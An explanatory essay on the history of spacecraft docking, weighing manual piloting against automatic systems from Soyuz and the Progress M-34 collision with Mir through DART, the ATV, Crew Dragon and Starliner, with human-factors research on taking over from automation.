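In June 1982 the automatic system shut down as Soyuz T-6 approached Salyut 7, and Vladimir Dzhanibekov took over and docked by hand. Brody includes this among the rescues that "would not have been possible without human intervention".

People rarely hear about an accident that automation prevents. If a computer corrects a drift early or switches to a working radar, the docking looks ordinary. If it breaks off the approach, people see a failed docking and can only guess whether there would have been a collision. Pilots also make corrections that nobody counts. But when a pilot takes over from a machine, people can see the failure the pilot has to recover from, and these ships had no automatic system ready to take over from a pilot. Chertok thought that even a simple computer could have stopped a pilot who was making mistakes like Beregovoi's and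 saved enough propellant for an automatic attempt.

A list of rescues also exaggerates the pilots' contribution if the automatic system might have succeeded anyway. If crews take over on 10 flights and dock on 9, but the automatic system would have docked on 7 of the 10, the pilots added two dockings, not nine. Once a crew has taken over, nobody can observe what the automatic system would have done.

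Soyuz T-2 shows how hard it is to guess whether the other method would have worked. Its crew thought the automatic system would have docked, but Chertok writes that the computer itself had switched off automatic control at about 200 metres because its program required a faster approach than the ship was making.

### What each side can still claim

A defender of pilots can point out that Igla caused more of the early failures than cosmonauts did, and that American crews docked even when equipment broke. Gemini 12 lost its radar, and the crew of Apollo 14 worked around latches that would not catch. Soviet pilots often lacked the instruments or practice to do the same, but Vladimir Shatalov had enough of both to dock Soyuz 4 by hand. Even Igla's chief designer, Armen Mnatsakanyan, told a ministry meeting after Soyuz 23 that continuing to use it was "tantamount to death". He had a motive to exaggerate,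 because he wanted to move his engineers onto its replacement, Kurs. The ministry dismissed him, and Igla went on to dock a series of Progress spacecraft.

That long run is the best argument for automation. Progress was based on Soyuz and used the same guidance system, but it docked 25 times in a row with nobody aboard to take over. Soyuz 3 also gives automation some support, since Igla brought the ship to within 200 metres before the pilot, Beregovoi, failed to complete the docking. Igla used 30 kilograms of propellant on its part of the approach, and Beregovoi then used more than 40 in two minutes. These were different tasks, so the figures don't measure relative efficiency, but they do show how quickly a confused pilot can use up the propellant needed for a second attempt.

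These claims are compatible. Automatic systems may be at least as good as pilots when everything works, while pilots are better at finding a workaround when something breaks. The overall success rate would then depend mostly on how often equipment failed, which differed between the two countries for reasons unrelated to the docking method.

### A fair comparison

The Soyuz T provided the closest thing to a fair test because it flew both with and without a crew. The first uncrewed Soyuz T to fly to a station, in December 1979, failed to dock on its first attempt because controllers began sending it instructions during a five-second self-check. It docked automatically the next day. On crewed flights of the same design, Chertok writes, the automatic mode "for reasons unknown" ended before docking more often than not, and a person had to step in.

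The presence of a crew may have changed the result, because designers and controllers are freer to stop an automatic approach at the first odd reading if a pilot is ready to finish it. There is only one uncrewed flight to compare, so bad luck could also explain the result.

A better test would use the same type of ship, the same port and similar lighting, and would give pilots and software the same measurements. Before each launch, the planners would randomly assign the last 200 metres to a pilot or the computer. They would count the flight under the assigned method even if the other took over, so that takeovers didn't remove difficult flights from either method's record. They would also agree in advance when a takeover was allowed, and count safe aborts separately from collisions and hard contacts.

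Such a test would need about 430 manual flights and 430 automatic ones to tell a success rate of 90% from one of 95%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Planners could learn more from each flight by measuring its closing speed, misalignment and propellant use instead of recording only whether it docked. To study rare failures, they would have to rely on simulators, where they could give the pilot and the computer the same broken radar or stuck thruster hundreds of times.

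## What happens when a person must take over from a failing automatic system?

A pilot who takes over partway through an approach has a harder job than one who has steered from the start. The ship may already be off course, and the fault that forced the takeover may also have removed the measurements the pilot needs. The pilot must know how far away the other craft is and how it is moving, and must have training for the situation, enough time, and permission to act. Soviet and Russian crews often had to manage without at least one of these.

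### Soyuz 8 and Soyuz 15

In October 1969 the crew of Soyuz 8 needed clearance from the ground to steer by hand, and their ship drifted too far from Soyuz 7 while they waited. The next day they had permission to try. Gerovitch reports that orbital manoeuvres brought the ships within 55 feet (17 metres) of each other, but the crew still could not dock by hand because they had no means of measuring their relative speed. Faster permission on the first day would probably not have been enough without that measurement. Officials blamed the cosmonauts anyway. Chertok later admitted that the designers had overestimated what people could do and had not trained them adequately in simulators for a failure of the automatic approach.

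The crew of Soyuz 15 had even less chance to help. In August 1974, Igla's error in measuring distance made their ship speed up towards the Salyut 3 station when it should have braked. A second automatic attempt also ended in a dangerous flyby. The crew then proposed docking by hand, but controllers refused because too little propellant was left. The official Soviet update, quoted by RussianSpaceWeb, described the episode as "rehearsing techniques for piloting the spacecraft in various flight modes".

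After the flight, engineers argued that the cosmonauts should have recognised the malfunction at once and switched to manual control. Training officials replied that this emergency wasn't on the list that crews prepared for. Gerovitch sides mostly with the trainers. The design had kept the crew in "cold reserve", watching the automatic system without taking part, so they weren't ready to act when it failed. They also had very little time, since they passed the station at 20 m/s, a speed at which a ship covers 200 metres in 10 seconds. Officials reprimanded both men, and neither flew in space again.

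Brody also gives an older Western account, in which the system failed at 100 metres, just when the manual phase should have begun. In both versions the crew depended on the automatic system to bring them to a point where they could take over. They also shared its propellant, and by the time anyone considered a manual approach, the failing system had used up what a pilot would have needed.

The programme gave pilots control of the end of the approach. It also set up a group in Mission Control to prepare procedures for such emergencies and advise the flight director during them.

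### Soyuz 25 and the rule that followed

Pilots kept that job until October 1977, when Vladimir Kovalyonok failed to complete the docking of Soyuz 25 with the new Salyut 6 station. Historians disagree about why the docking failed.

In Gerovitch's account, the ship had almost touched the station when the crew suddenly mistook the docking port for the station's underside and turned away. Several more attempts failed, and the ship ended up without enough fuel to back off, so it stayed close to the station for several orbits. The crew had arrived at a slightly unusual angle, and on this view, long practice on the simulator had trained them to reject the correct picture.

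Brody writes that the crew tried to dock five times and achieved a soft docking, or loose join, but never a full connection. Brody blames the docking fixture.

If Brody is right about the soft docking, the crew must have found the port at least once, so a mistaken view can't explain every failure. But he relied on Western histories from 1988 and 1990, before Soviet participants could write freely. Gerovitch drew on the memoirs of Chertok and Yeliseyev, who were involved in the programme. Chertok warns that memoirs are "inevitably subjective", and his explanation suits him because it clears the docking mechanism his own design bureau built. Both problems may have occurred on the same flight.

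Mission planners acted as if the crew had been at least partly at fault. They stopped launching crews in which no one had flown in space before. They also made automatic docking the norm again and let cosmonauts take over only if it failed.

This rule prevents a pilot from spoiling an approach that the automatic system could have completed. But a crew that follows it strictly docks by hand only when something has already broken. Crews on the later Soyuz T kept getting practice because the automatic system gave them trouble so often, and they would have had less with a more reliable one.

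### Two rescues and an attempt without radar

In June 1982, Soyuz T-6 had turned around to brake 900 metres from Salyut 7 when its computer failed and did not point the ship back at the station. Vladimir Dzhanibekov, who had flown to a station twice before, disconnected the computer, turned the ship himself and docked. Brody calls this a major achievement because of the distance.

Vladimir Titov had much worse luck on Soyuz T-8 in April 1983, when the protective launch shroud tore off the ship's radar antenna. Controllers broke their own rules and let Titov try to reach Salyut 7 by eye from 10 kilometres, which no Soviet crew had done before. He later said he had never trained for a manual approach and docking.

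Titov reported how large the station looked, and flight directors used his estimates to calculate how fast he was approaching. This worked until he was about 330 metres away, when the ship passed out of radio contact and he lost his only source of speed estimates. He used the ship's floodlight to get within 75 metres, realised that he was coming in too fast, and fired the thrusters to get clear. Titov had the authority to fly the ship but lacked the instruments and practice he needed. His decision to give up was still a good one, and it preserved both his own return home and the station's future use.

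In June 1985 Salyut 7 was drifting without any power, so it could not help an approaching ship find it. Dzhanibekov flew Soyuz T-13 to rescue it. This time he had a laser rangefinder, a night-vision instrument and a new optical guidance system, and he had trained specifically for a lifeless target. At 10 kilometres he entered the station's attitude into the ship's computer, which then resumed the approach.

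At 3 kilometres the crew's own measurements began to differ from the computer's radar data, and Dzhanibekov took the controls. He stopped 200 metres from the station because the Sun was behind it and he couldn't see well. He spent ten minutes circling the station to look for damage, then matched its roll and docked. Unlike the crews of Soyuz 15 and T-8, he could stop and look before committing himself.

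### Docking a cargo ship from inside the station

Mir's crew could steer an arriving Progress remotely with a system called TORU, which Russian engineers added in the early 1990s. Its two hand controllers were like those of a Soyuz.

Failures of automatic docking at Mir gave good reason to want a manual backup. In March 1991, Progress M-7 came within metres of hitting the station on its second attempt to dock. RussianSpaceWeb's *Mir's close calls* traces the problem to a missing antenna on the station's Kurs equipment. In August 1994, Progress M-24 failed to dock automatically and bumped into Mir on another attempt. A few days later, Yuri Malenchenko docked it using TORU, the manual backup.

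TORU was meant for short distances. Russian flight rules required an approach to be called off if Kurs failed more than a kilometre from the station, and earlier operators had taken over within 200 metres of it. By 1997, Russia wanted to know whether TORU could do more. Kurs came from Ukraine, now a separate country, and each Progress used up one Kurs set. *Collision in Space*, a paper from a NASA laboratory that studied human performance, says a Russian alternative would avoid a 400% increase in the system's cost.

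On 4 March 1997, controllers handed control of Progress M-33 to Mir's commander, Vasily Tsibliyev, when it was 8 kilometres away, the limit of the television system's range. The backup command link worked after the main one failed, but no picture appeared on Tsibliyev's screen. He gave up the docking and steered the ship away from the station while he and his crewmates tried to spot it through the windows. Their guesses at how close it came ranged from 30 to 200 metres.

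Investigators suspected that someone had set up the video equipment wrongly or that the Kurs radar had interfered with the signal. The controllers decided to repeat the test with Kurs switched off. This removed a possible cause of the lost picture, but also the operator's measurements of distance and speed.

A NASA flight director for that period gives a simpler reason in Daily Planet DC (2026): the Russians wanted to stop paying for Kurs, so they turned it off to practise without it. The two explanations are compatible, since the cost explains why anyone wanted a long-range manual system and the March failure explains why controllers also gave up the radar data.

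### The collision of Progress M-34

The second test took place on 25 June 1997. Tsibliyev was a former military jet pilot with a reputation as one of the best TORU operators, but Mir had no simulator, and he had last used one four months earlier, just before launch. He had rested for only two days in those four months, and the station had suffered a fire, coolant leaks and power failures. He had slept badly for two weeks. His pay depended partly on completing planned tasks, and he had already failed to dock one cargo ship.

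Controllers told Tsibliyev to save fuel for a later inspection flight around Mir, which gave him a reason to brake as little as possible. To make the approach safer, they also planned for the ship to aim for a point about 1,000 metres behind the station instead of at the station itself, and to start 400 metres to one side of Mir's orbital plane. He had little recent practice with such a path. When he took over at 6 kilometres, the ship was closing at an estimated 6.5 m/s instead of the planned 5.0, apparently by accident.

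NASA's 0.1% rule would have allowed 6 m/s at that distance, so the starting speed was only slightly too high by American standards. The difficulty was knowing when to slow down. Tsibliyev had to judge both distance and speed from the size of Mir on his screen, using a grid. For a station of width s at distance r, approached at speed v, the apparent angle θ and its rate of growth are roughly

θ = s/r and dθ/dt = sv/r².

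At a constant speed, the image therefore grows 16 times as fast at 250 metres as at 1,000 metres. It hardly changes for most of an approach, then grows very quickly when little time remains. NASA's *Progress Collision* quotes Michael Foale, the American astronaut aboard, as saying that Tsibliyev "couldn't determine accurately from the image that the speed was too high".

The picture was also poor. The ship was coming from above, so its camera looked down at Mir against moving clouds, and the low-resolution screen made the station hard to pick out. The camera's view was so narrow that Tsibliyev had to keep turning the ship to hold Mir in the frame, and these turns looked much like sideways drift. Firing the thrusters to turn could also add forward speed. The crew had a hand-held laser to measure the distance, but they couldn't see the ship through a window when they needed to.

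*Collision in Space* describes his control of the ship as very much "open-loop", meaning that he could not see the effect of his actions. He had his hands on the controls for about 16 minutes, so he was in the loop by any definition based on who steers, but he had no useful feedback on speed.

He began to brake continuously at about 250 metres, roughly a minute before impact. The ship hit at about 3 m/s. If it slowed steadily during that minute, it must have started at about 5.3 m/s, some 20 times what the 0.1% rule allows at that distance, and lost about 0.04 m/s each second. At that rate it needed

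5.3² ÷ (2 × 0.039) ≈ 360 metres

to stop. Tsibliyev was therefore only about 20 seconds late. The figures he left behind are rounded, so the true delay could have been anywhere from about 10 to 40 seconds, but it was short compared with the quarter of an hour that he had been flying.

He also thrust sideways to avoid the station, but the ship still hit it. Later simulations showed that many other manoeuvres would have prevented the collision, and that the ship would have passed by if he had done nothing.

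Progress struck a solar array and then the hull of the Spektr module, which began to leak air. The crew had about 28 minutes before falling pressure would force them to abandon Mir. Aleksandr Lazutkin, the flight engineer, had seen the impact through a window, so they knew which module to seal. They cut the cables running through its hatch and closed it about 11 minutes after the collision. According to SpaceNews, the loss of Spektr's solar panels left Mir with about half its power.

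The station was also spinning, and the computer that would have measured the spin was down. Foale held his thumb up against the stars to estimate the rate, and he and Lazutkin radioed the estimate to Moscow. Controllers there fired Mir's engines to stop the rotation. Tsibliyev had run into trouble because he couldn't see what was happening, but here the crew could see, and they were resourceful.

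### The argument over blame

Energia, the company that operated Mir, mostly blamed the commander, Tsibliyev. Speaking for the company, Ryumin (1997), in *Valery Ryumin's Comments at the STS-86 FRR (Flight Readiness Review)*, said that Tsibliyev had braked late and failed to cancel the ship's sideways motion. Ryumin also said that Tsibliyev should have acted at 400 metres to keep the station safe, but had continued the approach. By the braking estimate above, 400 metres was about the last point at which the ship could have stopped, which fits Ryumin's complaint.

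Aviation Week's *Cosmonauts not to blame for Progress collision, Stafford says* reports former astronaut Thomas Stafford's view that a series of decisions on the ground led to the collision. The head of a Russian commission said its report blamed neither Tsibliyev nor mission control and listed many contributing factors, according to The Irish Times' *Overwork led to 'Mir' problems, report says*.

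Energia had planned the test, so it had a motive to stress the commander's errors. But Ryumin also admitted that people on the ground had made mistakes, which supports Stafford's view. Managers had relied on Tsibliyev's good results in simulations and on earlier successes. They had also accepted the Cosmonaut Training Center's suggestion that the flight engineer take no part, which left Tsibliyev without a second person to help him.

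Some early accounts blamed the cargo ship. Discover reported that it was heavier than normal and had low pressure in its braking thrusters. *Collision in Space* discounts the ship's loading as a cause, because NASA found its centre of mass well within acceptable limits.

After the accident, several cosmonauts tried a similar approach in the Russian simulator, which helps test the charge of pilot error. Some missed the docking port and some hit the station. Only one braked successfully, and a Russian specialist said this was because "to some extent, he ignored the instructions". The results suggest that Tsibliyev's instructions were part of the problem, but they don't prove that any pilot would have crashed, because many of the simulations used a badly unbalanced ship that was harder to control than the real one.

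### A takeover in 2026

TORU still serves as a backup on the International Space Station. After Progress MS-33 reached orbit on 22 March 2026, one of its two Kurs antennas failed to deploy. Two days later, Sergey Kud-Sverchkov docked the spacecraft by remote control, as NASA's *Progress Cargo Craft Docks to Station Resupplying Crew* (2026) reports. He finished within six minutes of the planned time.

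Kud-Sverchkov had advantages that Tsibliyev lacked. He knew about the fault two days ahead, so he could prepare for a manual docking instead of reacting to a sudden failure. Oleg Kononenko, a senior cosmonaut, told Reuters that crews regularly practise manual approaches in training (*Russian space craft antenna problem forces manual docking with ISS*, 2026).

The table compares the cases.

| Flight | Information | Training | Time | Permission to steer | Result |
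|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuz 8 (1969) | No range or closing speed | Inadequate for this failure | Lost while waiting | Late | No docking |
| Soyuz 15 (1974) | Wrong range from Igla | None for this failure | Seconds | Refused | No docking |
| Soyuz 25 (1977) | Unfamiliar view, in one account | Simulator lacked that view | Several attempts | Yes | No usable docking |
| Soyuz T-6 (1982) | Little recorded | Two earlier station flights | Took over at 900 m | Yes | Docked |
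| Soyuz T-8 (1983) | Speed from the ground until 330 m | None | Short once contact was lost | Yes, against the rules | Safe abort |
| Soyuz T-13 (1985) | Laser rangefinder and optical sight | Specific to this flight | Could stop and look | Yes | Docked |
| Progress M-33 (1997) | No picture | Recent | Little | Yes | Near miss |
| Progress M-34 (1997) | Poor picture, no range | Four months old | A minute after braking began | Yes | Collision |
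| Progress MS-33 (2026) | One of two Kurs antennas out | Regular practice | Two days' notice | Yes | Docked |

All six unsuccessful attempts involved missing or misleading information, though for Soyuz 25 that depends on which account is right. Only two involved a lack of permission. The pattern is probably slightly exaggerated, because people investigate failures more closely than successes. For example, no inquiry examined what Dzhanibekov couldn't see during the successful Soyuz T-6 docking.

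### Why people struggle to take over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper that draws on earlier studies of industrial control and aviation. She argues that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the parts they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator must then watch the machine and take over when it fails.

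People are bad at both monitoring an automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and the operator needs more skill than usual because the process is already behaving abnormally. She concludes that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

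Her paper makes an argument but reports no experiment. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of that argument in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system (a program that recommends or makes decisions), and varied how much control the person kept. After the expert system failed, people who had a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to make decisions. Human-factors researchers call this grasp "situation awareness" and the difficulty of resuming control the "out-of-the-loop" problem.

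Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss of awareness was the change from active to passive processing. A person who has to work out each decision notices and remembers more than one who only reviews a machine's decisions. This explanation fits the crew of Soyuz 15 quite well but Tsibliyev less so, since he had been actively steering all along and lost awareness because of his instruments.

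Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis to see whether this effect holds more generally. They ranked the designs in each experiment from least to most automated, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely that ranking matched the ranking of people's performance. Kendall's tau runs from −1 (exactly opposite rankings) to +1 (identical rankings).

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
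|---|---|---|
| Performance when the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed completely | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped while it worked but made recovery harder when it failed. The correlation between degree of automation and recovery was −0.34, which means that, ignoring ties, people recovered better with the less automated of two designs about twice as often as with the more automated one. The harm was greatest when designs went from automating only the analysis of information to also automating the choice of action. In experiments that spanned this change, the correlation was −0.90.

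That last figure has strongly influenced advice about keeping people involved in decisions, but little evidence supports it. Six experiments crossed the line, and only two of them measured performance after a complete failure. The overall result is better supported, though the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, who lacked a cosmonaut's training and reason to pay attention.

Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the selection of experiments in the meta-analysis was reasonable, but doubt that such results predict what happens in real control rooms. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, so researchers should develop design principles from studies of actual complex work. Docking partly supports their caution. The laboratory finding concerns people who have become too passive, but Soviet crews also failed because of a missing antenna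 or an unfamiliar view.

Recent research on cars is also mixed. The meta-analysis *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) starts from conflicting results in earlier studies. Some found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often. A driver may supervise the system for hours, so Bainbridge's half-hour problem is more relevant to driving than to the last few minutes of a docking.

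### Are people really poor monitors?

Brody's remark that people are "good controllers but poor monitors" matches the average result of these experiments, but some cosmonauts monitored very well. On Soyuz T-13, Dzhanibekov compared two sources of data, noticed that they differed, and took over before anything went wrong.

Vladimir Lyakhov also overrode an automatic system on the way home from Mir in September 1988. A sensor problem delayed the engine burn that would bring Soyuz TM-5 out of orbit. The engine then fired by itself seven minutes late, and Lyakhov shut it down at once because he didn't know where the ship would land. On the next attempt, the automatic system cut off the engine and started a countdown to jettison the section that contained it. Lyakhov stopped the countdown. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the crew would almost certainly have died if he hadn't.

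Both men knew what to watch for and when, and had a good idea of what normal looked like, unlike someone monitoring a quiet display for hours. Their examples suggest that people can monitor a short, critical phase if they have an independent measurement or a clear expectation to check the machine against. We can't tell from them how often this works, because nobody counted the faults that crews missed without consequence.

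Designers can also give the person more to do. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which a computer found and identified a target, and a pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task with this arrangement than with full automation. Dzhanibekov had a comparable role on Soyuz T-13, where he gave the computer the station's attitude and checked its figures as it flew.

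The other half of Brody's claim also needs qualifying. Tsibliyev, Titov and Beregovoi were all controllers, not monitors. People control a ship well when they can see the effect of what they do and have practised enough to interpret it, as Shatalov had after 800 simulated dockings. Giving a person the controls doesn't provide that feedback or practice.

### Authority and responsibility

Gerovitch thinks the usual question of whether a person or a machine should have control leaves out an important part of the Soviet story, because controllers on the ground kept so much authority. A crew might have manual controls but not be free to use them. He writes that some missions failed because cosmonauts lacked the authority to use a function or did not get crucial information in time.

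The Soviet space programme wanted cosmonauts to follow instructions exactly, but also to improvise when the instructions no longer fitted. Gerovitch calls this a "paradox of disciplined initiative". During the first spacewalk, in March 1965, Alexei Leonov's spacesuit ballooned and he couldn't get back into his ship. The rules required him to report the problem and wait. Instead, he let air out of the suit without asking anyone, and got back inside. Gerovitch says the mission succeeded because Leonov "did not act like a perfect machine".

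One daring decision that worked is not a good reason to let crews ignore rules. Leonov could feel the state of his own suit better than anyone in Moscow, and he was most at risk. Titov was also free to act, but he couldn't dock without radar. Controllers are sometimes right to refuse a crew's request, as they probably were when the Soyuz 15 crew wanted to try docking again with little propellant.

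Gerovitch argues that for a combined system of people and machines to work well, the person in it must have "both the authority and the responsibility for decision-making". This is a more modest claim than saying pilots should have their way. Soviet officials repeatedly gave crews the responsibility without the authority. They blamed the crew of Soyuz 8, who had waited for permission as the rules required, and the crew of Soyuz 15, who could only watch because of the spacecraft's design.

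Progress M-34 is a harder case for this principle, because Tsibliyev had the authority to break off the approach. But other people had already decided to switch off the radar, begin 6 kilometres out, save fuel and leave the flight engineer out of the operation. Those decisions left him about 20 seconds short of the time he needed. He could be held responsible for how he flew the ship, but the people who made those decisions were responsible for the conditions he flew it in.

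## Why do most spacecraft now dock automatically, and what is left to the crew?

In 1997 Vasily Tsibliyev could steer a cargo ship towards Mir but could not measure its distance from the station. Spacecraft designed since then usually measure distance, closing speed and orientation for themselves, and most steer all the way to contact while people watch. Many have to, because cargo ships and satellites carry no pilot. Once engineers have built an automatic system for an empty ship, they have good reason to use it when the ship carries a crew. Neil Dennehy, the engineer quoted in NASA's *Space Rendezvous*, says more autonomy may eventually reduce the workload of crews and ground staff, but only if engineers "work up to that very carefully".

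### Sensors, hold points and backups

Gemini found its target by radar, and Russian ships still do. Most other designers have moved to cameras, laser rangefinders and lidar, which times pulses of laser light much as radar times radio pulses. Lidar works in sunlight or darkness and can measure the target's distance, direction and orientation. Dennehy attributes the change to the desire for fully autonomous docking, though that can't have required optical sensors, since Igla and Kurs docked ships by radar. Optical sensors also need less equipment on the target. A laser can work with a few passive reflectors, while Kurs needs powered radio equipment on the station.

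At longer distances, many spacecraft compare their GPS readings with the target's. Two receivers that are close together and use the same satellites have much of the same error. Subtracting one position from the other cancels most of this shared error, so the spacecraft can measure its position relative to the target more accurately than its position above the Earth.

Designers also changed the shape of the approach. Naasz, Zimpfer and colleagues, in *Flight Dynamics and GN&C for Spacecraft Servicing Missions*, describe a robot craft that NASA planned after losing the Shuttle Columbia in 2003, when it judged another crewed flight to the Hubble Space Telescope too dangerous. (A Shuttle crew made the flight in the end.) The robot might have found the telescope dead and tumbling, so it needed somewhere safe to wait while people worked out what to do. The planners chose a "safety ellipse", a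 path that circles the target's line of travel:

height above the line = A sin nt, and distance to the side = B cos nt,

where n is again the rate at which the target circles the Earth. The robot's distance from the line is √(A² sin² nt + B² cos² nt), which never falls below the smaller of A and B. If both are 100 metres and the robot loses power, it may slowly drift forwards or backwards, but it stays about 100 metres from the line and does not hit the telescope.

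From there the robot would have approached in stages, stopping about 10 metres away until it was authorised to proceed, then moving in to 1 metre and stopping again. It had two independent ways to take hold of the telescope: docking with bars at the telescope's base or grasping it with an arm.

Most modern docking approaches have similar hold points. If a hold ends only when someone gives permission, that person still decides whether the spacecraft continues, even though a computer does all the steering.

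Spare computers protect against broken hardware, but not against a fault in a program they all run. In its rules for deep-space craft, NASA (2024) warns that identical copies of software can meet the same unexpected condition and fail together. NASA prefers a backup that works differently and can do the whole job. The backup also needs a separate source of information, as one of NASA's spacecraft showed in 2005.

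### DART

The Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART) was a small uncrewed spacecraft, unrelated to the later asteroid mission of the same name. NASA launched it on 15 April 2005 to fly around an old communications satellite, MUBLCOM, without touching it. Nobody could send DART commands during the flight. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, the designers considered this consistent with a demonstration of autonomy.

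DART reached the satellite's neighbourhood as planned, but its navigation was already going wrong. Like most such software, its program kept predicting the craft's position and speed, then corrected each prediction with a measurement. In simplified form,

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction).

A higher gain gives the measurement more weight relative to the prediction. If the measurement and prediction differed too much, DART discarded its estimate and started again from its main GPS receiver. But that receiver's speed reading was wrong by about 0.6 m/s, so each restart gave the program a bad speed, and the prediction and measurement diverged until they triggered another restart. This happened about every three minutes for the whole mission. In three minutes, an uncorrected error of 0.6 m/s adds up to 108 metres.

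The program might have recovered if engineers hadn't lowered the gain late in development. As a simplified example with invented gains, suppose the speed stays wrong by 0.6 m/s and the program corrects the position once a second. Each second adds 0.6 metres of position error, and each correction removes a fraction of the total error equal to the gain. The error therefore levels off at 6 metres with a gain of 0.1, but at 60 metres with a gain of 0.01. When investigators reanalysed preflight test data, they found that the original, higher gain would have broken the cycle.

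DART kept firing its thrusters to correct errors that existed only in its calculations. People on the ground saw it using far too much propellant and realised that the mission would end early, but they could not intervene.

The next failure involved DART's main close-range instrument, a laser and camera system that at first gave only the direction to the target satellite, MUBLCOM. To make it measure distance as well, DART had to fly through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres, 200 metres behind MUBLCOM. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres, so the instrument never supplied the distance. It did supply the direction, with increasing accuracy, and DART flew straight at MUBLCOM.

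DART's collision avoidance system activated 83 seconds before impact. If the craft was already closing at its final speed of 1.5 m/s, it was then about 125 metres away and had room to stop. But the system used the same inaccurate navigation data as the rest of the craft. At the moment of impact, DART calculated that it was 130 metres from the satellite and backing away at 0.3 m/s.

Nearly four minutes later, DART's computer still had no record of a collision. It calculated that the propellant was almost gone and started the spacecraft's retirement sequence. About 30% of the propellant was left, but the computer had also overestimated how fast DART was using it. The target satellite survived, but DART had met none of its 14 requirements for flying near it.

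"There was not one single cause," said Scott Croomes, who chaired the investigation, in *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft's Failure, Chief Investigator Says* (2006). The team had known about the faulty speed reading but never installed the correction. Most of them didn't know the program used that reading, and their simulator modeled it as perfect. They skipped a proper test of the new gain because the launch was close. They had studied what would happen if a component stopped working, but not if it kept working and gave slightly wrong output.

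The investigation into DART's collision supports a criticism of missing safeguards rather than of automation in general, though DART is sometimes grouped with automation's failures. People had noticed the bad navigation hours before the collision, so a radio command to back away might have prevented it without anyone flying the craft by hand. A second distance sensor could also have prevented it. The investigators recommended that future craft have collision sensing "completely independent" of their main navigation sensors.

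### Orbital Express and the ATV

Two years later, the American defence research agency DARPA flew Orbital Express, in which a servicing craft, ASTRO, repeatedly released a small satellite and caught it again. ASTRO carried the same type of laser and camera instrument as DART, but it also had a separate set of cameras and a laser rangefinder, so a fault in either system could show up as a difference between their measurements. Controllers could send it commands, and in the early exercises it waited for their approval between steps.

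They needed that link in May 2007, when a computer that handled ASTRO's sensor data failed while the two craft were apart. ASTRO moved away from the satellite, and controllers took about a week to bring the craft back together. Naasz and colleagues record that by the end of the mission, Orbital Express had demonstrated automatic rendezvous and capture, transferred propellant, and replaced parts in orbit.

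The European Space Agency risked more with its Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), a cargo ship of about 20 tonnes that docked with the occupied International Space Station. The ATV navigated by GPS until it was about 250 metres away, then by two kinds of laser instrument aimed at reflectors on the station. Its three main computers voted on each decision, which protected the ship if one failed. A separate safety computer, running its own software, monitored the other three. If the ship left its safe corridor, this computer could take control and back the ship away with thrusters reserved for that purpose.

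The station's crew watched the ATV's approach on a screen and could order it to hold, retreat or abort, but they could not steer it. The ATV had no equivalent of TORU, and Europe relied instead on the ship's ability to move away from the station.

Before the first docking, in April 2008, controllers tested the escape manoeuvre far from the station, then had the ship approach to 11 metres and retreat. All five ATVs docked automatically, the last in 2014. Five successes are weak evidence of reliability by themselves, because by the formula used earlier for runs of successes, a ship with a success rate of only 55% would have a 5% chance of docking five times in a row. The escape tests are better evidence that a failed docking would probably have been harmless.

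### Crew Dragon

SpaceX's first Dragon cargo ships stopped beside the station instead of docking, and an astronaut grasped them with the robot arm. The next version, which comes in crewed and cargo models, docks by itself. It navigates by GPS, then by cameras and lidar, and stops at hold points on the way in, the last about 20 metres from the port.

Crew Dragon first docked automatically in March 2019, with no crew aboard. When Doug Hurley and Bob Behnken flew the first crewed mission in May 2020, Hurley steered by hand for a short test during the approach, then let the computer dock the spacecraft. Crews on later flights have monitored the approach. They can command the spacecraft to hold, retreat or abort, and can fly it themselves from touchscreens if the automatic system fails.

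By the end of 2025, Crew Dragon had carried 16 crews to the station and docked every time. That record puts the 95% lower bound on its success rate at 83%. Adding the uncrewed test and 13 flights of the cargo model raises the bound to 90%, if the two models are similar enough to count together. The same bound for the Shuttle, based on its 45 dockings, is 94%.

Some dockings recorded as automatic also depended on people to decide which measurements to trust, even though nobody steered. In March 2023 the ship carrying NASA's Crew-6 astronauts waited 20 metres from the space station because a sensor on one of its docking hooks gave a faulty reading. The wait gave engineers on the ground time to conclude that the hook was fine and send a software change that made the ship ignore the sensor. Soviet controllers had made the same kind of decision when they widened a tolerance for Progress.

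### Starliner

A hold point is less useful if the ship can't safely stay there or leave. NASA faced this problem in June 2024, when Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew the first crewed test of Boeing's Starliner.

Starliner was supposed to dock automatically after a planned period of manual flying. As it approached the station, its fault-detection software shut down five thrusters. According to NASA's investigation, quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), the ship could no longer move forward, and its control of pitch and yaw was degraded. It was "no longer capable of docking" until some thrusters were working again.

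Wilmore flew by hand for about an hour that day while controllers recovered four of the five thrusters that had shut down. The automatic system then resumed and completed the docking.

The normal response to such a fault is to back off, but the investigators agreed with the decision to continue because another approach or an immediate return to Earth could have made the thruster problems worse and put the crew at greater risk. Backing off delays a Progress with a suspicious reading by a couple of days, but docking may be the safest option for a crewed ship that is losing thrusters, and someone has to recognise when the usual rule no longer applies. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) quotes NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, as saying that the team had "appropriately challenged" the flight rules.

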